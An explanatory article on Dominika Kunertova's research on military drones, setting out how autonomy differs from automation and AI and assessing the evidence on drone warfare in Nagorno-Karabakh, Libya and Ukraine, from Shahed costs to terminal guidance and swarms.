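# Dominika Kunertova on autonomy in weapons and the hype around AI-enabled drones

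## Who is Dominika Kunertova, and what does autonomy mean in a drone?

Dominika Kunertova is a political scientist from Slovakia who studies military drones and other new weapons technology. A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, in her field mostly an aircraft, that a person steers from a distance or that follows a programmed route. Armed forces were already using drones in the 1960s to watch the enemy and direct artillery. In the 2000s and 2010s, the missile-carrying drone became the symbol of American counterterrorism. Since 2020, regular armies have used drones of nearly every size against each other in Armenia and Azerbaijan's fight over the territory of Nagorno-Karabakh and in the war in Ukraine. Kunertova argues that drones have changed how armies fight without revolutionising war, and that much public talk about new weapons is hype, meaning claims about a technology's effects that go beyond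 the evidence.

### Career and writings

Kunertova studied political science at Comenius University in Bratislava and international relations at Charles University in Prague, then earned a doctorate in political science at the University of Montreal, according to the Belfer Center's *Dominika Kunertova* page. The Atlantic Council's *Dominika Kunertova* page says she has also worked for NATO, whose drone policy she writes about, on strategic foresight at Allied Command Transformation in Norfolk, Virginia, and in support of capability development at the Brussels headquarters. She researched uncrewed military systems as a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies, and followed their use in Ukraine as a senior researcher at the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university. She was also partner country director of Vulnerabilities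 of the Drone Age, a project on future drone warfare with funding from NATO's Science for Peace and Security Programme.

Her most recent full-time post on record is a 2025–2026 research fellowship in the International Security Program of the Belfer Center, a research centre at the Harvard Kennedy School. The Belfer Center (2026) introduced its next cohort in September 2026, and her public profiles list no later full-time post. They also list her as a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, and an affiliate researcher at a Czech institute, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Dominika Kunertova* page.

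Her main texts on drones and hype begin in 2021 with *European Drone Clubs Stall Strategic Autonomy* and *From Robots to Warbots*, an October paper that nonproliferation.eu includes in its reading list on autonomous weapons. In 2022 she and James Rogers published the NATO project's report, *The Vulnerabilities of the Drone Age*. In 2023 she published *The war in Ukraine shows the game-changing effect of drones…* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and *Drones Have Boots* in *Contemporary Security Policy*. She wrote *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2024) with Stephen Herzog. King's College London published her *Embracing Drone Diversity* in April 2025, and that December she presented her current project at Harvard in a seminar, *Busting Tech Hype*. She also wrote *The Ukraine Drone Effect on European Militaries* and *Learning the Right Lessons* after Russia's full-scale invasion of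 Ukraine in February 2022.

### What the word "drone" covers

A photographer's quadcopter and an aircraft the size of a small aeroplane are both drones, and statements about "drones" often hold for only one of them. NATO sorts drones into three classes by maximum take-off weight, which includes the load, and Kunertova's 2023 article uses these classes. Class I covers drones under 150 kg, including those that fit in a backpack. Class II, the "tactical" drones, runs from 150 to 600 kg, and Class III covers anything heavier.

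The DJI Mavic, a small quadcopter that the Chinese company DJI sells to civilians, falls in class I. Such drones cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Soldiers in Ukraine use the Mavic to find enemy positions and correct artillery fire, despite its short range, short flight time and vulnerability to jamming, which blocks the radio or satellite signals a drone needs for control or navigation. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 belongs to class III. It carries its own weapons, can strike over a range of about 300 km from an altitude of 7 km, and costs around $2 million.

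Kunertova uses the classes because a drone's weight largely determines what an army can do with it. A TB2 does the work of a small warplane and is exposed to the same defences, so it depends on air superiority, which means enough control of the sky for one side to fly with little interference from the other. Infantry units use the Mavic, a cheap quadcopter that is easier to replace than the scarce TB2. Kunertova finds mostly very small and very large drones in Ukraine, so Class II hardly features in her account of the war.

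Loitering munitions fit the scheme badly, and Kunertova treats them separately. A loitering munition is a single-use attack drone that can wait over an area before it dives on a target and explodes. She places it between a drone and a missile in military function. It can circle like a drone while its operator looks for a target, but it destroys itself in the attack as a missile does, so an army has to count it as ammunition, by the number in stock and the price per shot. A TB2 is in her terms a platform, because it releases a weapon and flies home, while the American Switchblade 300, which has a range of about 10 km, is itself the weapon.

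Some weapons are hard to classify as loitering munitions. Russia's Iranian-designed Shahed-136 can carry 50 kg of explosives about 2,000 km. It costs roughly $20,000, compared with about $1 million for a standard cruise missile. Kunertova calls it a loitering munition, but says in a note that some analysts consider it closer to a propeller-driven cruise missile because it does not loiter to hunt for a target. That objection seems right by her own definition. Another borderline case is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small drone that a pilot steers through a live video feed from its nose, usually wearing goggles, and often flies straight into the target. In her 2025 paper, Kunertova describes it as a homemade loitering munition, built from commercial parts for less than $500.

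None of these labels indicates whether a person or software is steering the drone. A class III aircraft can depend on its crew for every turn, while a class I quadcopter may carry software that lets it follow a moving truck.

### Autonomy belongs to functions

Finabel (2025), an organisation of European land force commanders, uses a common definition of a drone as an aircraft with no pilot on board that an operator controls from the ground or that follows a preset route. This definition covers remote control and automation but not autonomy, which is distinct from both.

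Under remote control, a person watches a screen and steers the drone by radio. Automation means the machine carries out a pre-set task. For example, someone enters coordinates into a Shahed before launch, and the drone flies to them using satellite navigation and inertial guidance, which estimates position from the drone's own movements. If the target has left, the Shahed strikes the empty spot. Autonomy means the machine performs a function, such as navigating or choosing a target, without human input at that moment. A drone that compares the ground beneath it with a stored map and works out its own course corrections is navigating autonomously, because nobody set those corrections in advance.

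The practical difference shows when an enemy jams a drone's signals. A remotely piloted drone that loses its control signal loses its pilot, and a drone on a pre-set route that loses its satellite signal has only its inertial estimate of position, which drifts. A drone that navigates with its own camera needs neither signal, which is why Kunertova expects armies to want autonomous navigation. People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest, and so does Kunertova. She writes that "traditional fire-and-forget autonomy" fails against moving targets, whereas guidance by AI might not. If such a weapon only flies to a point chosen at launch, "automation" would be more exact.

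Autonomy is also different from AI. AI here mostly means software that has learned from many example images to recognise objects such as tanks, which is one way to make a function autonomous. A weapon that turns towards the strongest radar signal needs no learned model, yet it homes on its target without a person at the controls.

Calling a whole drone "autonomous" is therefore imprecise, because an attack involves at least five functions: take-off, navigation, target recognition, target selection and the decision to strike. Engineers can hand any one of these to software and leave the others to a person. For example, the Type-X, a 12-tonne armed ground vehicle under development at the Estonian firm Milrem Robotics, has a "follow me" mode in which it drives itself. *Autonomy in weapons systems*, from nonproliferation-elearning.eu, describes this mode as moving the first step of the targeting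 cycle from human to machine. The vehicle can move autonomously in this mode without necessarily choosing its own targets.

The usual terms for human control also work better when applied to each function separately. Kunertova distinguishes an operator "in the loop", who makes the decision for the machine, from one "on the loop", who supervises the machine, and one "out of the loop", who can only watch. The same operator can be in the loop for selecting a target and out of the loop for flying the drone.

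### A worked example

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last seconds to a target, usually one that a person has chosen. For example, a pilot flying an FPV drone towards a road might see a truck on the video feed and mark it on the screen. The software then looks for the same patch of image in each new frame, measures how far it has moved from the centre of the picture, and adjusts the motors to bring it back. It repeats this many times a second until the drone hits the truck.

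Terminal guidance covers the last stretch of the flight, where the pilot is most likely to lose the video feed. At 100 km/h the drone needs about eleven seconds to cover the last 300 metres. A truck moving at 30 km/h travels some 90 metres in that time, so a drone that flew to the truck's old coordinates would miss it. A pilot could follow the truck by hand, but only while the radio link holds, and the link tends to weaken as the drone drops low or comes near a jammer.

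The second version has the same airframe, but its software searches the video for anything that resembles a military vehicle and picks one itself.

| Function | Pilot marks the truck | Software picks the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Pilot | Pilot |
| Navigation to the road | Pilot | Pilot |
| Target recognition | Pilot | Software |
| Target selection | Pilot | Software |
| Decision to strike | Pilot | Pilot if the software waits for approval, otherwise software |
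| Last few hundred metres | Software | Software |

News reports could call both machines "AI drones". The first drone's program only has to track a patch of the image, and it need not represent the target as a truck. It can still fail, for instance if smoke hides the truck and the tracker switches to something else, but a person chose what to attack. The second drone's program has to tell a military truck from a civilian one, which is a harder problem. Kunertova points to research in which tiny changes to a picture altered how an AI system classified it, and says such systems match patterns without understanding the situation around them.

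Human approval is also a matter of degree. According to Kunertova, an operator may have only a few seconds to accept or reject a target the AI has identified, and operators are prone to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine despite its mistakes (or, in her use of the term, of distrusting it without good reason). Even in the first version, if the link fails after the pilot has marked the truck, nobody can call the drone off when a bus pulls alongside.

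An AI-enabled swarm is a set of drones that communicate and coordinate among themselves, so that if one is shot down, for example, the others can divide up its task. Kunertova borrows the term "fake swarms" for drones that are launched together but don't coordinate. Fifty Shaheds flying pre-set routes may overwhelm an air defence by number alone, but none of them responds to what the others do. In 2023 she wrote that AI-enabled swarms are immune to jamming. That looks too strong, because she also says the drones must exchange large amounts of data, and if they do so by radio, an enemy can try to jam it.

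### Two claims that often travel together

Two claims recur in public debate about drones. The first is that drones have revolutionised war, and the second is that AI now runs them. In *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, a memo for the Hudson Institute, Fried (2025) writes of a tactical revolution in Ukraine but doubts that aerial drones will stay dominant as defences improve. An article from the Czech Technical University (2026) combines the two claims when it describes cheap drones "capable of autonomous control" as fundamentally changing the nature of modern conflicts. A reader could easily conclude that autonomy is causing the change.

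Drones can transform a war without being autonomous. An FPV drone flown by a pilot in goggles, with no AI on board, can destroy a tank that costs thousands of times as much. If enough pilots do this every day, armies may have to hide their vehicles, scatter their troops and rebuild their units around drones. Autonomy could also spread without transforming the war, if software flew the last seconds of every attack but the front line stayed where it was.

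The two claims also require different evidence. Judging the first means examining whether drones determine who holds ground, whether older weapons still work beside them, and how armies reorganise. For the second, one has to count how many drones at the front use software for each function. Combat video, the evidence most people see, is of little use for that count, because a clip of an FPV drone hitting a tank looks much the same whether a pilot or a tracking program flew the final 300 metres.

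## Have drones revolutionised war in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine?

Kunertova argues that the game-changing effect of drones "depends on the game", as she put it in the title of her 2023 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She thinks drones are necessary but not sufficient for winning a modern war, and that most arguments about their effect go wrong because they treat all drones as one type of weapon.

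### Air power and ammunition

Some drones extend air power and, like warplanes, are expected to return, so they have to survive enemy fire. Kunertova finds that large drones work best in uncontested airspace. American drones could circle for many hours over Afghanistan or Somalia because the people below had few weapons that could reach them. Where neither side has air superiority, the same drones are slow and expensive targets.

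Other drones are used as ammunition. An army expects to lose every one it fires, so each drone only has to survive until impact, and the army can still gain if most of a salvo never reaches its targets. Success depends on a low price, large numbers and good intelligence about where the targets are. Kunertova thinks enthusiasts tend to forget the need for intelligence, which is harder to meet at longer range.

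Small scout drones fly in what military writers call the air littoral, the airspace up to about 3 km above the ground. They are hard to detect there and cheap to replace. An army can use them without controlling the sky above. Kunertova considers scouting the most important job small drones do in Ukraine, although videos of exploding tanks get more attention.

It follows that the same model can look decisive in one war and nearly useless in the next. The Bayraktar TB2 has done both.

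### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in 44 days in the autumn of 2020, and its government used digital billboards in Baku to show footage of drone strikes. Many observers concluded that the war showed how future wars would be fought. Rubin (2020) wrote in *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War* that unmanned weapons and electronic warfare might predominate on future battlefields. Others called the drones a "magic bullet", and a German defence institute judged that Germany's forces would have had little chance against such an opponent.

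Kunertova gives a much less dramatic explanation, writing that the TB2 succeeded "only because" Azerbaijan won air superiority early and its drones stayed beyond the range of Armenia's short- and medium-range air defences. Her source is *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* (2020), by Shaan Shaikh and Wes Rumbaugh of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. They report that most of Armenia's air defences were obsolete Soviet systems, and that the TB2 flew too high for them even when their crews could detect it. Armenia also had some newer Buk and Tor missiles, which probably shot down a few drones, but it deployed them late and in small numbers. Russian-supplied jamming equipment disrupted the Azerbaijani drones for only four days.

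The study supports everything in her sentence except the word "only". According to Shaikh and Rumbaugh, Azerbaijan's loitering munitions struck Armenia's large S-300 air defence systems early in the war, and Azerbaijan reportedly converted old An-2 biplanes to remote control and flew them to the front to draw out Armenian air defences. Uncrewed aircraft therefore helped create the air superiority that Kunertova treats as the reason for their success. By 2025 Kunertova was herself writing that the TB2 had enabled Azerbaijan to overwhelm Armenian air defences.

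The drones also did more than destroy tanks. TB2s found targets far behind the front for Israeli-made loitering munitions, according to CACI Analyst (2021), and by the third week Armenian units were running short of ammunition and reinforcements were failing to reach them. Kofman (2020) still saw this as more an evolution in air power than a revolution, because air attack has long devastated large ground forces with poor air defences. On that reading, the new element was that a state could buy this kind of air power for about $2 million an aircraft.

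Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) test the revolution thesis more systematically by splitting it into three claims: that drones evade air defences and so favour the attacker, that they help weak actors against strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. Nagorno-Karabakh gives little support to the last two. Azerbaijan was already the stronger side and had Turkish surveillance and electronic warfare equipment. It also sent special forces through Armenian lines and used mercenaries in the ground fighting.

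Their best evidence comes from Libya, where the same drone failed and then succeeded within a year. Turkey gave the government in Tripoli twelve TB2s between May and July 2019. The opposing Libyan National Army, which had modern Russian-made Pantsir air defences, destroyed nearly all of them within a few months. In November Turkey sent air defence batteries and a powerful jamming system called KORAL, which blinded the Pantsirs. Tripoli's drones resumed their strikes and helped break the siege of the city. Even so, Tripoli lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020. The case is close to a controlled comparison, which is rare in war, and it supports Kunertova's argument better than her own example does.

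Calcara and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on press reports and open sources. They examine only drones of the TB2's class, so we cannot tell from their findings what happens when an army has hundreds of thousands of FPV drones.

### Large drones and small scouts in Ukraine

Ukraine had bought up to two dozen TB2s before the full-scale invasion. In the first weeks, the drones hit Russian convoys, and in April 2022 they distracted the defences of the cruiser Moskva while Ukrainian Neptune missiles sank it. Ukrainians wrote songs about them. Then Russia's air defences began to work properly, and Ukraine lost almost all its TB2s within months, as Meduza (2025) reports. The remaining drones flew short reconnaissance missions. Russia's equivalent, the Orion, achieved little.

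The opposite happened with the small scout drones. Kunertova reports, citing research by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, that drones cut the time artillery needs to find and hit a target from about half an hour to between three and five minutes. A truck that stops for ten minutes, once fairly safe, is now in serious danger. Gunners also waste fewer shells when they can watch where each one lands.

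Kunertova nevertheless says the change has an "evolutionary, not revolutionary, flavor", because drones were already doing the same jobs in the 1960s, though on a far smaller scale. Very few weapons would count as revolutionary if they had to perform a new task, and a six- to tenfold gain in speed, available to ordinary infantry units, could change tactics more than many new tasks would.

She has since revised her view. In her 2025 paper, she writes that small drones have "transformed the battlefield" tactically but are "not revolutionary in shaping war outcomes". *The drone revolution?*, an academic article, criticises the debate for sorting analysts into believers and sceptics with little room between them. Kunertova's later position falls somewhere between the two. It is easier to defend than her earlier one, but nobody can fully test a claim about outcomes while the war continues.

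Kunertova also supports her case that people remain central by arguing that drone warfare has become less remote and less reliant on high-end technology, citing her 2023 article *Drones Have Boots*. American crews in the counterterrorism campaigns could strike from another continent with some of the most advanced aircraft in the world. In Ukraine, ground troops fly cheap commercial drones for their own units. Those units need technicians, data analysts and software engineers on the battlefield as well as pilots, and other soldiers to protect them all. On this account, drones are part of an army's ground operations and require more people than advertisements for unmanned war suggest.

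### What a Shahed costs

The Shahed-136, which Russia first bought from Iran in 2022, is the clearest case of a drone used as ammunition. Kunertova writes that each one cost about $20,000 and that Ukraine intercepted more than 80% of them. If exactly 80% are intercepted, Russia must launch five, on average, for one to get through. Those five cost $100,000, a tenth of the price of a standard cruise missile.

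Later estimates change the calculation considerably. Black (2025), in *Russian Drone Warfare*, gives a reported price of $200,000 for each drone Russia imported and about $35,000 for each one it now makes itself. The interception rate has changed too. During a two-day attack in May 2026, Ukraine's air force reported that it had shot down or suppressed 1,473 of the 1,567 drones it counted (94%), according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026).

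| Price of one Shahed | Cost per arrival, 80% intercepted | Cost per arrival, 94% intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (early estimate) | $100,000 | about $333,000 |
| $35,000 (made in Russia) | $175,000 | about $583,000 |
| $200,000 (imported) | $1 million | about $3.3 million |

The price of imported Shaheds should be paired with the lower interception rate, since both date from early in the campaign. On those figures, each Shahed that got through cost as much as the cruise missile it was supposed to be cheaper than. Domestic production restored a large part of the cost advantage, but better defences have since reduced it again by much of that amount.

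None of these figures allows for payload. A Russian Kalibr cruise missile carries roughly 450 kg of explosives, nine times a Shahed's load, so nine Shaheds would have to get through to deliver the same weight. Even at Kunertova's original prices, that would cost $900,000, almost as much as the missile. But this comparison favours the missile, because it assumes that every cruise missile gets through. If Ukraine shoots down half of them, each one that gets through costs Russia $2 million. Russia also sends cheap decoys alongside the real drones, and shooting them down may raise the interception rate without protecting anything.

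Cost per arrival also leaves out what the defender spends. Kunertova stressed in 2023 that Ukraine was using up scarce air defence missiles on cheap drones, and in 2025 she still wrote that the cost ratio strongly favoured the attacker. That is no longer true of every defence. Ukraine's Sting, a small drone that hunts other drones, brought down more than 300 attacking drones in May 2026. Each Sting costs about $2,300, and Ukraine could use fifteen against one Shahed and still spend less than Russia did.

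### The forecast about Iranian drones

In October 2022, as Ukrainian cities were losing power, Kunertova wrote in The Conversation that calling Iran's drones a gamechanger would overstate their significance. A few months later she wrote more firmly that such low-tech drones would have no major military impact on the war. In RUSI's *What are kamikaze drones and why is Russia using them in Ukraine?* (2022), the air power specialist Justin Bronk also predicted that they would not change the course of the war. ECFR's *No loitering* similarly noted that Shaheds could hit only fixed targets chosen in advance, but it warned that large numbers could saturate Ukraine's air defences.

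Kunertova's forecast has held up for the ground war. Shaheds do not clear trenches, and no account of Russia's advances attributes them mainly to these drones. The forecast was less accurate about scale. Russia launched 43 Shaheds at Kyiv on the day in October 2022 that prompted much of the alarm. The May 2026 attack was some 36 times as large, though it covered the whole country and included other types of drone. Kunertova had assessed a low-tech import from Iran, which Russia later turned into a mass-produced weapon of its own.

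Her forecast also depends on a narrow meaning of "military impact". In the same 2023 article she describes Shaheds and cruise missiles destroying a third of Ukraine's electricity grid within a week, and Ukraine exhausting its air defence missiles in response. An attack that uses up the enemy's interceptors has a military effect, even if the drones hit only power stations. By 2025 she was listing the exposure and exhaustion of Ukrainian defences among the main tactical developments of the war.

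### Casualties and victory

Casualty estimates from the front line are the strongest challenge to Kunertova's argument. Re: Russia (2025) reports estimates that, by mid-2025, drones caused as much as 70% of Russian losses in personnel and equipment. A year later, The Kyiv Independent attributed around 80% of all battlefield casualties to small explosive drones. These figures are rough. Drones film their own hits, which makes them easier to count than shell wounds, but deaths from drone-directed artillery may be counted under artillery.

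Drones may also have turned the campaign in Ukraine's favour. Russia's advance largely stalled in 2026. Ukraine's defence minister reported that 35,203 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in April, a month in which Russia took only 141 more square kilometres. That is about 250 casualties per square kilometre, though the figures come from a warring party. By this account, Russia was losing soldiers faster than it could recruit them. Michael Carpenter, a former American ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, told The Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's innovation in uncrewed weapons and tactics had negated Russia's two main strategic advantages, its larger population and its geographic depth.

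These numbers undercut Kunertova's 2023 claim that the number of soldiers dying in firefights confirmed "the continued centrality of human, not machine, combat". By the same reasoning, deaths from drones in 2026 have to count against it. Her expectation in The Conversation that soldiers in armoured vehicles would do most of the fighting also looks dated. The think tank CEPA describes "kill zones" 10 to 20 km deep where drones regularly destroy equipment and people, and vehicles that cross them are easy to find. Kunertova can still say that humans remain central, because people fly most of the drones and infantry still has to hold the ground, but then her contrast between human and machine combat no longer means much.

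Her better defence is that killing soldiers is different from winning a war. Drones can slow an offensive, she argues, but they cannot retake lost territory. An article in Small Wars Journal quotes the historian Lawrence Freedman making a similar argument, that victory requires control of territory and therefore ground forces. The article adds that fighting which neglects control of land tends to be long and costly. Ukraine's deep strikes give the argument some support. Reuters estimated that they forced Russia to cut oil output by 300,000 to 400,000 barrels a day in April 2026, yet Russian oil revenues still rose over the year because war in Iran had pushed up prices.

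This reply is more convincing when applied to an attacker than to a defender. Russia needs to take land, which drones alone will not do, but Ukraine needs above all to stop Russia from taking more. A weapon that inflicts more losses than Russia can sustain for each square kilometre serves that aim directly. Casualties become strategically important once an army cannot replace them. The reply also relies on a standard that no weapon could meet. Tanks and aircraft have never won a major war by themselves, yet historians still say that they changed war.

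Drones were also not the only reason the advance stalled. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told The Kyiv Independent that Russia's loss of access to Starlink, the satellite internet service, was truly game-changing. Russia had also missed its recruitment targets for drone pilots by a wide margin, and the price of the fibre-optic cable that makes some of its drones immune to jamming had risen about eightfold. These are the sort of supporting conditions Kunertova has in mind when she says that the effect depends on the game.

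Lee also thinks that Russia closed the drone gap in 2025, and that this partly explains its advances that year. If so, the front has moved with the drone balance in both directions, which counts against the view that drones have only tactical effects. But neither side has kept its advantage for long because, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) had already explained, most of the technology is commercial, so each army can soon copy what the other has invented.

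## How much autonomy and AI is there in the drones actually used?

In the wars Kunertova writes about, software has mostly been used to fly drones along their routes and through the last seconds of an attack, while people have chosen most of the targets. She has written about autonomy in weapons since at least her 2021 paper *From Robots to Warbots*. In *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog of War*, Kunertova and Herzog (2024) examined AI in Ukraine and found drones that could recognise objects and guide themselves through the final approach, but judged that these abilities were far from changing the balance of forces.

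### Harop, Kargu and Shahed

In her 2023 article, Kunertova names the Israeli Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh and the Turkish Kargu in Libya as loitering munitions that drew notice before the war in Ukraine, but she does not discuss how either finds its targets. Evidence on how they do so comes from manufacturers, the United Nations and other analysts.

The Harop's operator watches video from its camera, picks a target and can call off the dive. According to most public descriptions, the Harop can also home in on radar signals, so the operator only has to send it to an area where enemy radars are switched on. In that mode it selects targets autonomously, but without AI. If a Harop hits a truck, which emits no radar signal, an operator almost certainly chose the target from the video. If it hits an air defence radar, either the operator or the homing mode could have selected the target, and film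 of the dive would not show which.

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had attacked retreating troops a year earlier with drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a 7 kg quadcopter, and that these weapons needed no data link to an operator. News outlets took this to be the first time a machine had hunted people on its own. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* says only that the drones may have included a Kargu-2, and that it is hard to know for certain whether a machine made the decision to kill.

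The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the Kargu with both an autonomous and a manual mode. After the UN report, it said that the drone was autonomous only in navigation and that an operator carried out every strike. STM had a commercial reason for each description. An investigator can tell from a Kargu's wreckage what its hardware was capable of, but would need the drone's stored data or its crew's account to learn who chose the target.

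The Shahed-136 only follows a route that people set before launch, which is why Kunertova considers it most effective against fixed sites. It can still cope with a good deal of jamming without any AI, because between jammers it can pick up its satellite signal again and correct its drift. Kunertova notes that a drone jammer works over 10 km at most, so Ukraine would have to spread jammers across the whole theatre. A jammer with that radius covers 314 square kilometres, so matching Ukraine's area of about 600,000 square kilometres would take some 1,900 jammers even with no overlap, while NATO members had promised hundreds.

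### Where the AI is in Ukraine

Much of the AI in Ukraine's drone war runs on computers on the ground. Kunertova and Herzog write that it is used most to analyse satellite images and to work out where publicly available photos and videos were taken, and that software from the American company Palantir supports most Ukrainian targeting. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites and front-line units, and also takes in live drone video. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a program called Avengers helps find targets in the video, and Delta passes them to units that can strike. A quadcopter with no AI on board can therefore take part in an attack in which AI helped find the target.

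According to Kunertova and Herzog, the American Switchblade 300 has object recognition, and the Russian Ovod and the Ukrainian Scalpel have terminal guidance. Ukraine's Saker Scout can identify 64 types of Russian target. They say that Ukraine's AI-enabled drones are still "not fully autonomous", because the drones report what they find to pilots, who then attack with FPV drones.

Their own source for the Saker, a 2023 Forbes article by David Hambling, seems to conflict with this. Its headline is "Ukraine's AI Drones Seek and Attack Russian Forces Without Human Oversight", and they do not explain why they discount it. They may well be right about normal practice, but the headline describes an exception they should have rebutted or acknowledged.

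The Institute for the Study of War came to a similar overall view in June 2025, writing that neither side had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale. It uses "machine vision" for software that memorises the image of a target and follows it, and it does not count a drone with this software as fully AI-enabled, because a person still has to pick the target. A few months earlier, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who once advised Ukraine's government on defence and innovation, had published a report to dispel myths about AI on the battlefield, according to Nover (2025), who interviewed her for the news outlet GZERO.

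Even simple tracking could fail. Russia added machine vision to its Lancet-3 loitering munition in the second half of 2023. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Kunertova and Herzog write that Russia seems to have fielded the weapon too early, on a promise that it would identify and attack targets without human help, and then had to issue a "product recall". Western experts doubted that the Lancet had ever been that automated.

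In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of a less ambitious weapon, the Tyuvik light attack drone. An operator picks the target, and software can then complete the attack without satellite navigation or a link to the pilot.

### Jamming, cable and cost

Jamming is the main reason to put autonomy software on a drone. Kunertova and Herzog explain that jamming led some developers to experiment with autonomy so that a drone could finish its attack without a radio link or satellite signal.

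A lack of skilled pilots is another reason to automate guidance, although Kunertova and Herzog do not put it this way. They report hit rates of 10–15% in newly formed units whose commanders owe their posts to political connections, and of up to 70–80% in expertly trained units. They give these figures to show how much drones depend on people. Judging by the same figures, guidance software would be worth more to the less accurate units. At their low-end price of $400 for an FPV drone, a unit that hits 15% of the time spends about $2,700 per hit. If software raised its hit rate to 50%, the unit could pay about $930 more for each drone without spending more per hit. An expert unit that went from 80% to 90% could pay only $50 more.

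In 2025 the software was probably not that good. That May, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years said publicly that the technology was still "raw". It had trouble following moving targets and could not recognise a target 500 metres away through an FPV drone's camera. Low resolution helps explain the short range. In an image 640 pixels wide that covers 120 degrees, a seven-metre truck is roughly four pixels long at 500 metres and 21 at 100 metres. Better cameras and processors would help, but they would raise the price of a weapon whose main attraction is that it is cheap.

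The short range of the software matters because of where Russia puts its jammers. Terminal guidance can complete an attack if the link fails after the drone has locked on. But another Ukrainian manufacturer said in 2024 that Russia was jamming along the front line rather than near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected to a drone after launch. A drone that loses its link that early is too far away to see anything it could lock on to. It would also have to navigate by itself, which takes more software and processing power.

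Both armies turned to a simpler remedy, fibre-optic cable. The drone unwinds the cable in flight and uses it to carry video and commands, which jammers therefore can't block. The pilot stays in control and the drone needs no AI. Russian forces used these drones to considerable effect from mid-2024, and by spring 2025 Ukraine was racing to catch up.

Kunertova and Herzog wrote before cable drones had spread, so their explanation needs correcting. Jamming pushes armies away from radio, but autonomy is only one alternative, and cable is another. Cable has since become much more expensive, which may have shifted the balance back towards software.

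### Swarms and software that picks targets

Autonomy would bring a larger change if drones could divide up the work among themselves. Kunertova writes that such drones, unlike those in a "fake swarm", would have to exchange large amounts of data with each other and with ground stations.

The number of possible connections grows quickly, from 15 among six drones to 1,225 among 50. Engineers can reduce the traffic by letting each drone communicate only with its neighbours, but then news of a destroyed target takes longer to spread, and two drones may attack the same wreck.

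In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described a Russian drone that seemed to be a step towards a real swarm, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in test groups of two to six. Each carried a 3 kg warhead and a Jetson, a small computer for processing video, and navigated by the terrain below.

The drones' wings had different colours so that they could recognise each other. If they coordinated by sight, a jammer would have less to block, and Kunertova's claim that AI-enabled swarms are immune to jamming would be more plausible than when she made it. But a drone can get little information from a wing's colour beyond which drone it is looking at.

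The same drone reportedly detected, classified and selected its own targets, and needed no operator to approve the strike. If so, Russia relied on software for every function after launch. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from one side's expert describing an enemy weapon, and a list of components cannot prove how the software behaved in the air.

Ukraine made a comparable claim within days. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation, announced that Ukraine had tested in battle a "mothership" drone that could carry two FPV drones up to 300 km and use them to find and strike targets autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous either country's systems were because they were still being tested.

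Software that picks its own targets has to be far more reliable than software that follows a target someone has marked. Suppose a program monitoring a road recognises 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. If two military vehicles and a hundred civilian ones pass, it will flag about two military vehicles and five civilian ones. Near the front, where most civilians have left, the same program would wrongly flag far fewer civilian vehicles.

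Kunertova and Herzog mention that an enemy can also try to mislead the program with decoys, concealment and false data. Both armies drive Soviet-designed vehicles, so a program that correctly recognises a T-72 tank still has to determine whose it is. The Institute for the Study of War expected AI drones to start with narrow tasks such as striking armoured vehicles or aircraft, which have more distinctive shapes than a van carrying soldiers.

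### What Kunertova expects from AI

Kunertova is more sceptical about the technology's current state than its future. In the abstract of *Learning the Right Lessons* (2025), she criticises "techno-optimists" for making the path to operational effectiveness look too straightforward, and points to problems in developing, integrating and deploying new uncrewed systems. She also writes there that AI research promises "major breakthroughs in autonomous drone operations".

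Her 2024 paper with Herzog gives examples of such problems. After training an AI model, developers have to test the weapon live many times before anyone can rely on it. Ukraine's many drone models follow different safety standards, which makes them harder to repair and use together. At the front, cold drains batteries, and drones may depend on satellite internet that a private company can refuse to provide.

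Other obstacles are economic and political. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Ukraine was short of investment, computing power and people with AI experience. It also cited an expert at CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center who said the commercial and open-source technology Ukraine relied on was reaching its limits. Russia was spending heavily, but the Kremlin was tightening control over the volunteer groups behind much of the country's drone innovation.

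Kunertova has been more doubtful about AI in command. In 2024 she and Herzog cited scholars who argue that no amount of data and computing power can make up for AI's limits in that role. These scholars say war requires commanders to find the best explanation for unexpected events, whereas most military AI looks for patterns it has encountered before. A year later Kunertova expected breakthroughs in support for command and control too. The two positions are compatible if AI sorts the information and a commander still decides, but "no amount" is a strong claim about a technology that is improving quickly.

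Two of the 2024 paper's other judgements look weaker now. Kunertova and Herzog thought Russia was unlikely to make major AI breakthroughs, given sanctions, the emigration of technology experts and shrinking resources. If the reports about Russia's swarm drone are right, it could build on foreign components and did not need its own breakthrough. They also wrote of "goggled human operators in decline", which looks like a small case of the hype that Kunertova criticises. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still expected both armies to need large numbers of ordinary FPV drones over the coming months, because these were cheaper.

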